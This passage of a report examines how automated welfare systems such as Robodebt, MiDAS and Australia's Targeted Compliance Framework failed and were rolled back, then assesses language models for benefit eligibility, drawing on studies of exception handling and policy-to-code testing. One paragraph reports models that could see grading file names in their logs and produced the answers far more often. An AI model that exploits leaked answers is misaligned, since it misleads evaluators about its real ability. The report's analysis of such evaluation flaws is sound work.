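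Whoever receives the measurements also needs the authority to stop the system. Harfield ran Robodebt's rollout but could not declare an incident, and her superior could dismiss the suggestion of declaring one without checking any debts. An agency can avoid relying on one person's judgement by setting a limit in advance. For example, it could check 30 random findings a week and stop issuing new ones if three or more are wrong. If 20% of findings were wrong, this rule would have a 96% chance of stopping the system in the first week. If only 2% were wrong, the chance of an unnecessary stop would be about 2% each week.

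## Why did it take years to stop the systems and repair the harm?

When an agency finds a serious error in an automated component, it has to stop the component, reverse the component's wrong decisions and undo their consequences. Each step is usually harder than the one before. An official may be able to stop a component by changing a setting. To reverse a decision, staff have to work out what the correct decision would have been, often from old evidence. Undoing the consequences can depend on employers, lenders and courts, and some losses are permanent.

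In the earlier invented example, Michigan's formula billed a shop worker $8,750 that she did not owe. Suppose the state took $3,000 of that from her wages before it noticed the mistake. Switching off the software would not return any of that money. Reversing the finding would cancel the remaining $5,750 and entitle her to a $3,000 refund. But if she had already missed her rent and lost her flat, the refund would not get the flat back.

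| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | January 2015, before launch | April 2014 | 2013 |
| Switch-off | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 (all-or-nothing rule) and November 2019 (risk model) |
| Review of past decisions | 2020, mostly in bulk | Finished in 2017, case by case | Case by case, after parents applied |
| Repayment | From 2020 | As the review reversed findings | Part of the compensation |
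| Compensation | First settlement approved in 2021, second due for payment by the end of 2026 | Settlement approved in January 2024 | €30,000 payments to 19,000 parents by June 2021, with more since |

Michigan was the quickest to switch off its system, 16 months after the first clear warning. Its claimants then waited almost eight and a half years for a court to approve compensation.

### Collection that carried on

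The Michigan agency turned off automatic fraud findings after staff told its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. But the agency did not accept that the method had been unlawful. On 4 September 2015 an official at the US Department of Labor wrote that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and an automated system could not make the decision. Moffet-Massey replied a week later that staff had spent "countless hours" going through the rules and had found no such limit. In November the Labor Department formally found that Michigan had broken federal regulations.

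An agency that considers its old findings lawful has little reason to cancel them. That may help explain why the state kept taking Kristen Mendyk's wages until July 2016.

Collection was also largely automatic. MiDAS sent out monthly notices, set up payment plans and started the seizure of tax refunds. Debra Singleton, who ran the collections unit, could not stop any of this and had no part in deciding who had committed fraud. Her staff told callers who wanted to dispute a finding to hang up and ring customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its freephone numbers.

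Some fraud findings still affected people after they filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy in the United States can cancel many debts, but a creditor can object if a debt arose from fraud. When someone with a fraud debt filed for bankruptcy, agency staff usually prepared a file for the state attorney general, whose lawyers decided whether to object. The unit that prepared these files had no procedure for checking whether a finding was right, and its manager did not know that software had been making fraud findings. The lawyers could have caught a false finding, but they would have been working from a file that nobody at the agency had checked.

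### Reversing decisions in bulk or one by one

Michigan reviewed 62,784 findings individually. If each review took half an hour, a figure assumed for illustration, the work would take about 31,400 hours, or a year for 17 people.

Australia mostly avoided having to work out what each person had earned in each fortnight, which would often have been impossible. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and the Federal Court declared the debt of Deanna Amato, a former benefit recipient, invalid. The government then cancelled debts based even partly on averaging and refunded what people had paid. As a result, some people who had been overpaid kept the money.

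The Robodebt debts based on an average could be cancelled in bulk because they all had the same defect. The harm from a learned risk score is harder to repair. If the Dutch model selected a family partly because the parents were foreign, the selection was unfair, but the family may still have made a mistake on its claim. Cancelling every decision that followed a selection would reverse some correct ones, while leaving them all in place would leave the harm unrepaired.

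### Who got compensation?

Claimants in Michigan had to bring several lawsuits. Some of them and the United Auto Workers union began a federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in 2015. It ended in early 2017 with a settlement that committed the agency to reviewing its computer-made findings. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in the state courts, sought damages. The Michigan Supreme Court had to rule on it twice, in 2019 and 2022, before it was settled that the claimants had sued in time and could seek damages from the state.

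Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. That is about $6,700 each before any legal fees, and it reached fewer than one in ten of the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS wrongly accused. The state had already refunded money it had taken, but many people had spent their refunds on the lawyers who helped them get it back. The refunds also didn't cover the other losses Carr lists, including homes lost to foreclosure, repossessed cars and credit records that still cause people to fail checks.

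The claimants in the *Cahoo* case did worse against the agency's supervisors. Under American law, officials are personally liable for violating someone's constitutional rights only if the law was already clear at the time. In 2023 the federal appeals court found that the remaining claimants had not shown that the agency's procedures violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). This protected the supervisors from paying damages, but the court did not find that the procedures were good or lawful. Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent to new kinds of automation because courts are less likely to have already ruled against a new method. Moffet-Massey, for example, had argued that automatic findings were unprecedented when Michigan introduced them.

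Katherine Prygodicz started the robodebt class action after the department had twice pursued her for a debt of more than A$14,000. The case led to two settlements. The first was worth A$112 million on top of the refunds, or less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people due refunds, before legal costs. After the Royal Commission published its evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each.

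A lump sum can reduce a welfare recipient's benefit if the rules count it as income. Under the invented rules in the earlier Robodebt example, someone who received A$3,800 in one fortnight would lose their $500 benefit for that fortnight. In September 2026 the government announced a bill to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. It expects people to receive the money before the end of the year, more than seven years after the scheme stopped.

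The Netherlands promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By June 2021 it had paid this to 19,000 parents, at a total of at least €570 million. The total has since grown to billions of euros, because more parents have applied and the state also compensates their children, pays off many private debts and assesses larger losses individually. A flat payment reaches people faster than an assessment of each loss, but it is too small for the worst affected, so the Dutch government needed both.

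Money cannot repair all of the harm. More than 1,000 children of affected Dutch parents went into care. It is hard to show that debt caused any particular placement, and a court reconsidering one must also consider that the child may have lived with another family for years.

### Michigan retires its old system

Michigan ran its benefits on the same system for another 11 years after switching off the automatic fraud findings. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency expected the replacement, MiUI, to be fully working in 2025. Carr names Deloitte as the contractor. The first phase slipped from December 2025 to 23 February 2026, according to *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency Announce February 23 Go-Live Date for MIUI* (2026) from SBAM, the state's small business association. The agency called it a partial launch in *UIA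 services, including MIWAM, will be unavailable Feb. 19-22* (2026). The full system opened on 9 November, the Daily Press reported in *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026).

Before the full launch, the agency closed its website, phone lines and offices for a week while staff moved current and historical records (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). It also retired MiWAM, the online portal that had opened alongside MiDAS (InsuranceNewsNet, 2013, *New unemployment insurance system open for business*). People who missed a deadline to certify that they were still looking for work could certify for past weeks afterwards, which was a sensible precaution, although their payments might arrive late.

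Moving the records is the riskier part of the rollout, because evidence went missing when the agency moved records in 2013. Anyone who disputes an old decision now depends on what staff copied. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that state officials want to automate routine work so that staff have more time for unusual claims. That is a reasonable aim, provided that staff also handle cases where a letter went unanswered.

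Michigan and 13 other states are suing the Labor Department for taking back several million dollars meant for improving unemployment systems (Hedin, 2026, *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*).

### Australia's penalties for job seekers

Australia was slow to stop its next faulty system, despite its experience with Robodebt. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which started in July 2018, penalises people on unemployment and similar payments who miss compulsory tasks such as job applications and appointments. Its software applies written rules. Someone with enough failures enters a "Penalty Zone", where their third new failure can cost them four weeks of payments, after which they have to reapply.

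In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the section on cancelling payments, so officials had to consider whether cancellation was right for each person. But the software still cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that this had unlawfully ended the payments of 964 people. At the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), policy staff assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that policy staff understood the new law.

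Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused these cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted in September, when the risk was still uncertain, but thought it should have acted well before July.

DEWR had a strong case for pausing the cancellations earlier. If it had paused them and the lawyers had turned out to be wrong, some people would have kept about A$1,450 that they could lawfully have lost. Because it waited, people living below the poverty line bore the financial loss from the error.

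The pause was also incomplete. After the July decision, another 45 people lost payments through automatic cancellations under a separate provision, which DEWR paused on 24 September. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened cancellation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

Meanwhile, DEWR was finding coding errors, one of which came from its own repairs:

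| Error | Found | Repaired | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two faults kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | April 2020 and June 2021 | August and September 2023 | 1,165 |
| Those repairs left people in the zone after staff had removed a failure from their record | February 2024 | April 2024 | 73 |
| People entered the zone before staff had finished assessing them | May 2024 | June 2024 | 88 |
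| People had two days too few to get back in touch before losing their payment | September 2024 | DEWR paused the cancellations that month | Not known by November 2024 |

In June 2025 a review by Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable, and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound.

Repayment started slowly. DEWR first wrote to the 964 people in June 2025, 11 months after the pause. By 1 December, 604 of them had received A$872,964 in total, or about A$1,445 each. DEWR paid only people it thought would have kept their payment if an official had considered their case lawfully. Others could send more evidence, and anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make another claim. The Ombudsman called this unfair because it made people find old records to correct the government's mistake. Some of the 964 probably would have lost their payments under a lawful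 decision too, but nobody made that decision at the time, and officials trying to work out three years later what it would have been had less information.

DEWR paused more penalties in March 2025 after finding failures that affected over 10,000 people, according to the Australian Council of Social Service. That October it also paused decisions about people who refuse work, according to its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. The government then set aside A$44 million, mostly for human decision-makers, The Point (2026) reported. In June 2026 the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, told senators that repairs needed more time because they were complex, according to Shepparton News.

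Two penalties restarted on 26 October 2026. One cancels payments when people do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and the other suspends payments when they refuse a suitable job.

In August, Duggan made the restart conditional on software changes, system tests and better guidance for decision-makers (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). DEWR and Services Australia have also agreed who must check what when a law changes, which addresses the misunderstanding of 2022. Penalties that reduce or cancel payments for repeated failures remain paused until a person makes the key decisions, probably in early 2027. The paused penalties include the cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful.

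In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations on the department's own advisory group object that the department has not shown how the new process prevents unlawful decisions. They add that automated suspensions continued throughout and that people routinely wait more than three hours on the phone to contest a penalty. One of the organisations, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that the government illegally cancelled about 310,000 people's payments. The Ombudsman's figure of 964 covers a single provision.

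The critics are right that at least one safeguard was missing. The 2022 law required DEWR to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules for treating people fairly when software is involved, but DEWR was still considering comments on a draft when the penalties restarted. It also didn't begin inviting people to claim compensation for earlier cancellations until that month.

In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR promised that cancellations would not resume until it could clearly demonstrate that the process was lawful. Brookes (2026), in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, reports that advocates doubt the department's assurances that the software now works. Publishing the test results would help settle this disagreement. It would be worthwhile because the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in the year before the pause,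 and an error in just 1% of them would affect 800 people. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the Antipoverty Centre has published a guide to help recipients contest penalties.

### How to plan a rollback before launch

An agency can make all of this easier by preparing for it when it designs the system.

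**A tested off switch.** The switch has to stop the actions that follow a decision as well as the decision itself. In Michigan, these included notices, tax seizures, wage deductions and bankruptcy referrals. Before launch, staff could switch the component off on a copy of the live system and list every letter and action the system still produces. Such a test might have revealed the separate provision that affected 45 Australians, and the letters that continued to threaten cancellation. In late 2025 DEWR was still holding back the unlawful cancellations by hand, which works only as long as staff remember every case.

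Staff need a manual fallback so they can carry on without the component. If the component helps pay people, the fallback has to keep paying them, for example at the last correct amount. If it looks for debts, most of the work can wait. The department behind Robodebt, for instance, could have gone back to its old number of staff investigations without harming anyone. Arkansas had no such fallback when a judge barred its home care algorithm.

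**Stored inputs for each decision.** For every decision the agency should keep:

- the record as the software read it, and the version of the rules it applied;
- the notice, with evidence of whether it arrived;
- any reply, including faxes and scanned documents;
- for a learned component, the model itself and the score it gave.

With these records, staff can rerun a decision after a correction and find everyone else affected by the same error. Keeping so much personal data creates risks, so the agency also needs a date for deleting it, after the period for appeals and reviews ends. If a machine learning model trains on past decisions, staff also have to correct the reversed decisions in its training data.

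**A delay before collection.** If an agency makes *r* findings a week, waits *D* weeks before collecting and stops the faulty component after *W* weeks, then the number of findings that have already reached collection is

*r* × (*W* − *D*), or zero if *D* is longer than *W*.

MiDAS made its 40,195 computer-only findings over about 100 weeks, or roughly 400 a week, and collection could begin about four weeks after a finding. The table assumes that nobody appeals.

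| Weeks until the agency stops the component | Weeks before collection starts | Findings already in collection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 38,400 |
| 100 | 12 | 35,200 |
| 8 | 4 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 |

A longer delay does little good if nobody checks the findings. With quick checks, it can mean the agency only has to withdraw letters, not return money.

Michigan now has a partial version of this rule. It stopped collecting overpayments on claims filed since March 2020 while it deals with protests and appeals, and by December 2023 it had refunded more than $13 million to workers. But a pause that depends on an appeal does not protect someone who never saw the notice. A better rule would start the time limit only once the agency knows the person has received the notice.

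Delaying a penalty that stops a benefit can help, even if the delay is only a few days. The Ombudsman suggested giving Australian job seekers in the Penalty Zone five days to get back in touch or explain themselves before a suspension. But any delay makes an agency wait longer for money it is really owed, and some debtors will move or spend the money. With a 12-week delay instead of a four-week one, Michigan would have waited two more months to collect from the 15% of people whose computer-made findings survived its review.

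## What changes when the added component is a language model?

A language model can read a pay stub, a letter or a page of regulations, which neither a rules engine nor a risk score can do. Several states now want to use that ability on benefit cases, including Michigan, which ran MiDAS.

### Michigan's case reader

MiCARA (the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant), the food assistance tool, reviews a case line by line and flags inconsistencies for a caseworker. A separate tool copies information from scanned documents, such as pay stubs, into the record, where staff can check it.

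The state told reporters that the case reader runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform for language models and other kinds of machine learning, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). (SNAP is the US food assistance program.) The state did not name the model. The tool probably contains a language model, since it reads case files, but that isn't certain.

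MiCARA found less than $9 in potential errors per review, which looks low. Michigan's payment error rate was 9.89% in fiscal year 2025, and *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) reports that this level of error could cost the state $300 million. At the 10% cost share for Michigan's error rate, that implies about $3 billion in benefits a year, or roughly $180 a month for each of the state's 1.4 million recipients. About $18 of that would be errors. Since a review covers a whole household, a tool that caught every error in typical cases would find at least $18 per review.

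This comparison is rough. The reviewed cases may have contained fewer errors than most, and some errors do not show up in the case file. But some of MiCARA's findings may be false alarms, and the state still has not published the false-alarm rate.

David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could check relatively few cases by hand, while the tool could scan every case and direct staff to the riskiest. He also said it could target the cases "most likely for fraud". That description is worrying because the tool looks for inconsistencies, most payment errors are honest mistakes, and MiDAS caused harm by treating discrepancies as fraud.

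In July 2026 the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, asked the department for its records on the tool. Its letter, the ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), requests:

- results of any tests before the state bought the tool;
- error rates for people with limited English or incomplete documents;
- records of false or fabricated output;
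- whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its flags;
- what the state tells applicants about the AI;
- whether the state sought federal approval.

The question about reasoning matters most for the caseworkers who are supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. Dutch staff who received files without reasons could not tell why the model had picked those files. On 30 November, Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) still described the states' systems as untested.

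Florida lawmakers approved $4 million for machine learning to find food assistance errors, and Democratic members of Congress questioned the plan in August, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026). New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims, Axios reports.

### How many false flags can a state afford?

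The strongest argument for tools like MiCARA comes from a simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), which used federal audits of food assistance cases to compare ways of choosing what staff check before a payment goes out. A risk score identifies which cases to open but not where to look, so the simulation assumes that reviewers spend 10 minutes on each part of a case and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. An AI flag identifies a specific discrepancy, so the simulation assumes that reviewers need only five minutes to check it and, if it is a real error, correct it 80% of the time.

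In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) start at or above the 6% threshold for cost sharing.

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Risk score alone | 25 of 27 |
| AI flags alone | 19 of 27 |
| Both together | 26 of 27 |

Where both approaches worked, the risk score alone typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combination. AI flags alone did worst because Chohlas-Wood assumed that they could not detect income that households never reported. In Massachusetts, for example, the flags could not detect enough errors to bring the state's error rate below 6%.

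These results depend on the simulation's assumptions that the AI catches 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are right. Nobody has measured either figure, and Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that real performance is largely unproven.

A much worse tool would still be cheap for the state. At the simulation's labour cost of $30 an hour, checking 100 flags costs $250. If 80 flags are right and reviewers correct 80% of those errors, they correct 64 errors at about $4 each. If only 20 flags are right, they correct 16 at about $16 each. Both amounts are tiny beside a possible bill of hundreds of millions of dollars, so a state has little financial reason to reduce false flags. But with the worse tool, 80 of the 100 flags would be false, and the households involved might wait longer for food assistance or have to find more documents. The simulation does not measure these effects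 on households.

### Four new ways to be wrong

Language models can misread facts. For example, a model might read a pay stub showing $640 for two weeks and record it as $640 a week. The claimant's calculated monthly income would then be about $2,770 instead of $1,390. Both the pay stub and the record show $640, so a reviewer in a hurry may not notice the mistake.

A model can also invent a fact or a rule, especially if it doesn't have the right text. Many chatbots search an agency's manuals and write an answer from the passages they find. According to *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026), search tools that match words look reliable when testers use the agency's language but often fail on questions in plain language. For example, someone might type "my boss cut my hours" when the manual refers to a reduction in earned income. Adding related words to the search only partly solved the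 problem.

A language model can give different answers to the same case. In one 2026 test, researchers asked GPT-5-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, about each of 43 cases three times, and its answers were inconsistent on 4 of them. In a benefit office, two people with identical circumstances could get different decisions.

Finally, a model can lose track of exceptions, and its supplier can change it without telling the agency that uses it. The same 2026 study offers evidence on both problems.

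### A rule with an exception to its exception

The study used an invented law on who may fly a spacecraft. Part of it works like this:

- Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over do not need either.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

An applicant therefore passes if they have 500 hours and a licence, if they are at least 60 and the mission is not orbital, or if they have 1,000 hours. The table applies the rule to four people who meet all the law's other requirements.

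| Applicant | 500 hours and a licence? | 60 or over, not orbital? | 1,000 hours? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65, 200 hours, no licence, not orbital | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aged 65, 200 hours, no licence, orbital | No | No | No | No |
| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The last two applicants come from the study. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, rejected both on all three attempts. The 60-year-old meets the ordinary requirement, so the exemptions don't matter.

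Benefit law has similar layers. For example, many of the new Medicaid restrictions exempt disabled people, so a model that omits an exemption would cut off benefits for the people that exemption protects. In a tool like MiCARA, the same mistake would produce a false flag that a caseworker would have to catch.

### The exception-chain study

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on 225 cases under four sets of rules: two requirements for British citizenship, the spacecraft law, and an insurance policy for construction projects. None of the rules concerned benefits. Each model received the full text of the rules and a tidy list of facts, so the test did not include reading documents. Each model answered every case three times, and the majority answer counted.

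The strongest models made no mistakes on the citizenship rules. These are the results for the 68 spacecraft cases:

| Model | Wrong in March 2026 | Wrong in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 (10%) | 1 (1.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 (9%) | 8 (12%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | Not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 (25%) | Not retested |

In March, Opus 4.6 erred only by denying people who qualified. But in April, three of four model setups made the opposite error, approving an insurance claim that the policy excluded.

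Asking the model again would not have helped. When Opus 4.6 was given each of its seven failed cases ten more times, it got all 70 answers wrong. A month later, the model, under the same name and with the same instructions, answered nearly all the spacecraft cases correctly.

The study concludes that the model changed without announcement. That is plausible, because errors this consistent do not disappear by chance. But the researchers could not see what the supplier had done, and their own testing software had been faulty before. An earlier version of the study put GPT-5.3's score on a set of insurance cases at 27%, when the correct figure was 64%. The researchers also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce. Sonnet 4.6's two extra errors could easily be chance.

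Opus 4.6 improved, so an agency that tested it in March would have had an outdated error rate by April. An update could also make a model worse. If an agency has to reverse old decisions, it may be unable to rerun them, because the supplier holds the model and can change or withdraw it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3 during the study, which made a retest impossible.

Clearer instructions increased Opus 4.6's total errors from 7 to 24. When told to consider each exemption independently, the model made four wrongful denials instead of seven, but it also approved 20 people who did not qualify. The full spacecraft test included only one such set of instructions, so a better one may exist.

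The study has a conflict of interest because its authors work for Aethis, a company whose product uses a language model to write rules and a separate engine to apply them. The engine got every case right, but it was running the same hand-checked rules that defined the right answers, so its perfect score shows only that it applies those rules exactly.

The error rates also don't apply to ordinary claims, because the test cases were deliberately difficult. By the formula given earlier for random checks, a perfect score on 68 cases gives 95% confidence only that the error rate on similar cases is below about 4%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake. Still, the two strongest models in the table made no errors, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. For agencies that buy the best models, lost exceptions may soon be a smaller problem than unannounced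 changes.

### Tests on other eligibility rules

An earlier test produced errors in the opposite direction. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) studied a website that tells tenants in Missouri whether they probably qualify for free legal help. Ordinary code checked fixed requirements such as income, while a language model applied each legal aid office's own rules about which housing problems it takes on.

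Eight models each responded to 48 combinations of a tenant's problem and an office's rules. The 384 answers included 83 unnecessary follow-up questions and 49 wrong acceptances, but only three wrong rejections. The models' instructions were written to avoid turning away people who qualified. This result and the spacecraft test suggest that an agency's instructions can strongly influence which mistakes a model makes.

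GPT-4-turbo did best, matching the authors' answers in 39 of 48 cases. Two of its nine apparent errors were the authors' mistakes, and in another case the rule was ambiguous. The authors had expected GPT-4o, a newer model, to do better, but it matched only 31. They think this is because they had refined their instructions using GPT-4-turbo. Replacing a model with a better one can therefore make a system worse until someone adjusts the instructions.

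A language model can also apply the wrong version of a law. MiDAS looked back six years, so a model reviewing such claims would need the law as it stood at the time. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) describes a 2026 test on French tax law in which a standard search never found the correct version of a provision. In another test, based on 51,956 Chinese court judgments, nine language models strongly favoured the newer law.

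### Three ways to divide the work

Agencies can use a language model for eligibility in three main ways.

| Design | What the model does | Typical error | Effect of an unannounced update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | Reads the file and the law, and gives an answer | Misses an exemption | Decisions may change |
| The model extracts facts | Turns documents into entries for a rules engine | Records two weeks' pay as one week's | Recorded facts may change |
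| The model drafts code | Writes rules that people test before use | Leaves out a temporary rule | None, until someone asks it for new code |

**The model decides.** This design is the simplest to build, since the agency only has to supply the law and the case file, but it is also the hardest to correct. The model's written explanation may sound convincing without matching how it reached the answer. Staff also cannot fix one faulty rule without risking changes elsewhere, as the extra instructions for Opus 4.6 showed.

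*PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for behavioural health organisations in which GPT-4 extracts details such as a person's age, monthly income and savings. Formulas that people wrote from government websites then use these details to estimate which benefits the person can get. The developers did not trust GPT-4 to judge eligibility because its information could be outdated or wrong.

Simpson and colleagues also compared this design with models working alone, using 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts, and the company's engine applied the rules.

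| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 900 (94.8%) |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 879 (92.6%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 (91.8%) |

The combined system has a modest advantage over the models working alone. Its guidance had been refined on other cases from the same tasks, while the models working alone used standard instructions. GPT-5.4 alone scored only 63%, mostly because of the format of those instructions. The engine applies rules exactly, so the combined system's 49 errors must have come from the extracted facts or the rules.

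Small reading errors add up when a decision depends on many facts. If a model reads each of 12 facts correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all 12 right in only 89% of cases. At 99.9%, the figure is 98.8%. Not every wrong fact changes the decision, but the rules engine treats every fact it receives as true.

Facts that require judgement are harder to extract than income or age. Moon and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to follow families' progress through a Canadian child welfare agency's case notes. The model could help show whether work on a family's goals was under way, but it missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise. Staff most wanted help with those developments. Michigan's fraud penalty depended on a similar judgement about whether someone had meant to mislead the agency.

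**The model drafts code.** Once people have tested and approved the code, it gives the same answer every time, and a change in the language model cannot affect it. Staff can also trace a wrong decision to a particular line. But somebody still has to enter the facts in the record, so agencies may want to combine this design with extraction.

### Can a model turn benefit policy into code?

Models can write working code from legal text, but it is hard to tell whether the code is right. In the earlier invented example, a shop worker gets $300 a week, minus half of anything she earns above $100. A model might plausibly turn this into:

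benefit = 300 − ½ × (earnings − 100)

| Weekly earnings | Correct benefit | What the code pays |
|---|---|---|
| $180 | $260 | $260 |
| $60 | $300 | $320 |
| $900 | $0 | −$100 |

The code passes a test that uses only the shop worker's $180, but it gives the wrong benefit to people who earn very little or a lot, because it doesn't keep the benefit between $0 and $300. Income averaging would similarly have passed any test that included only people with steady pay.

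Such mistakes are easier to look for in code than in a model's answers. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes a method that turns legal provisions into Python code, with separate parts for rules and exemptions, so that programmers can test each part and lawyers can inspect a diagram of the result. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a similar project that produced rules close to those people wrote, but warns that a model can write a rule that looks right but is wrong. Neither project dealt with benefit law.

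Tests can also be based on the programmer's misunderstanding of the law. If the same person interprets the law, writes the tests and checks the code, a wrong interpretation will pass, as it did in Glenn's 2017 check of Robodebt.

Bae tried to avoid this by comparing code with independent records. The study concerns a Korean law that defines which companies are small or medium-sized and can therefore get certain tax and other advantages. It uses 10,901 statements in which listed companies reported their own status for a given year.

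Bae first wrote the rules by hand, and that version agreed with the companies' statements 89.1% of the time. Some of the remaining gap came from an ownership test that Bae had left out. A temporary rule outside the main text of the law also let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. Without this rule and a related limit, agreement for 2015 to 2017 fell from 89–90% to 83–86%. Changes to benefit laws often come with temporary rules like this, and a model given only the main text will miss them.

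The records also helped settle a dispute about what the temporary rule meant. Two interpretations gave different answers for 189 company statements, and Bae's interpretation matched 130 of them.

Four models then wrote versions of the code: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B. Bae gave them different selections of the law, including none, the current law and the provisions in force on the right date. No selection was reliably better across all four models. Supplying the right provisions appeared to help more when Bae graded the code against the hand-written version than against the companies' statements. An agency that grades a model against its own interpretation of the law could therefore overestimate how well the model works.

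Bae also had to discard a first round of tests because the models ran in a folder containing the project's files, and the names of files used for grading appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, a model given no legal text named the correct revenue limit every time, compared with 60% of the time after Bae moved the tests to separate folders. An agency testing a supplier's model on its own cases would also need to keep the answers where the model can't access them.

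Past records can be a bad standard for testing new code, because the decisions in them may have been unlawful. If Michigan tested new code against its 2014 fraud findings, code that repeated the mistake of spreading income over a quarter would score well. Appeal rulings are a better standard because independent judges have applied the law, though they leave out everyone who never appealed. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that checks whether California's food assistance decisions are legal. It uses appeal rulings, the state's policy manual and the notices that explain decisions to claimants.

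## What should be checked before launch, and what does the law now require?

Before an automated component affects many people, an agency can find the written legal authority for each automated step, test the component on cases drawn from the statute, replay old cases, run the component in shadow mode, pilot it on a small group, and give a named person the power to refuse the launch. The cheaper checks come first in this list. No single check would have caught every fault in Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch model.

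### Finding the legal authority for each step

Before launch, the agency should list each step the component takes without a person, and a lawyer should write down the legal provision that allows it. The steps have to be small, because a broad entry such as "recover overpayments" looks lawful when benefit agencies generally have that power. A list for Robodebt would have needed separate entries for dividing a yearly income total over fortnights, treating a missing reply as agreement and adding a 10% penalty. No provision supported any of these as the scheme used them.

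The same exercise would have exposed the legal problem with MiDAS, since Michigan law gave the job of examining claims to the agency's designated representatives. In the Netherlands, a lawyer would have had to explain why the model scored people on citizenship when it could have used lawful residence.

But a lawful rule can still be harsh. A lawyer could have cited valid legal authority for the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, because the courts accepted it until 2019. A list of legal provisions also would not reveal coding faults, such as Robodebt counting some earnings twice.

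### Testing against the statute

A tester who has not seen the code reads the law, invents a person, and works out by hand what the law gives that person. The component then has to produce the same answer.

Australia's Social Security Act counts income in the fortnight when a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Suppose someone earns $2,600 in each of two fortnights of harvest work in December and draws a benefit of $500 in each of the other 24 fortnights. The benefit falls by half of any fortnightly income above $100, as in the earlier invented example.

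| | Under the Act | With income averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $200 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | $500 | $450 |
| Debt over 24 fortnights | $0 | $1,200 |

Averaging fails the test, but it would have passed if the person had worked only one fortnight, because $2,600 divided by 26 is $100, which does not reduce the benefit. Each provision therefore needs several test cases, including some that the tester expects to cause trouble. Another case to test, based on the word "first", is a person who works in one fortnight and gets paid in the next.

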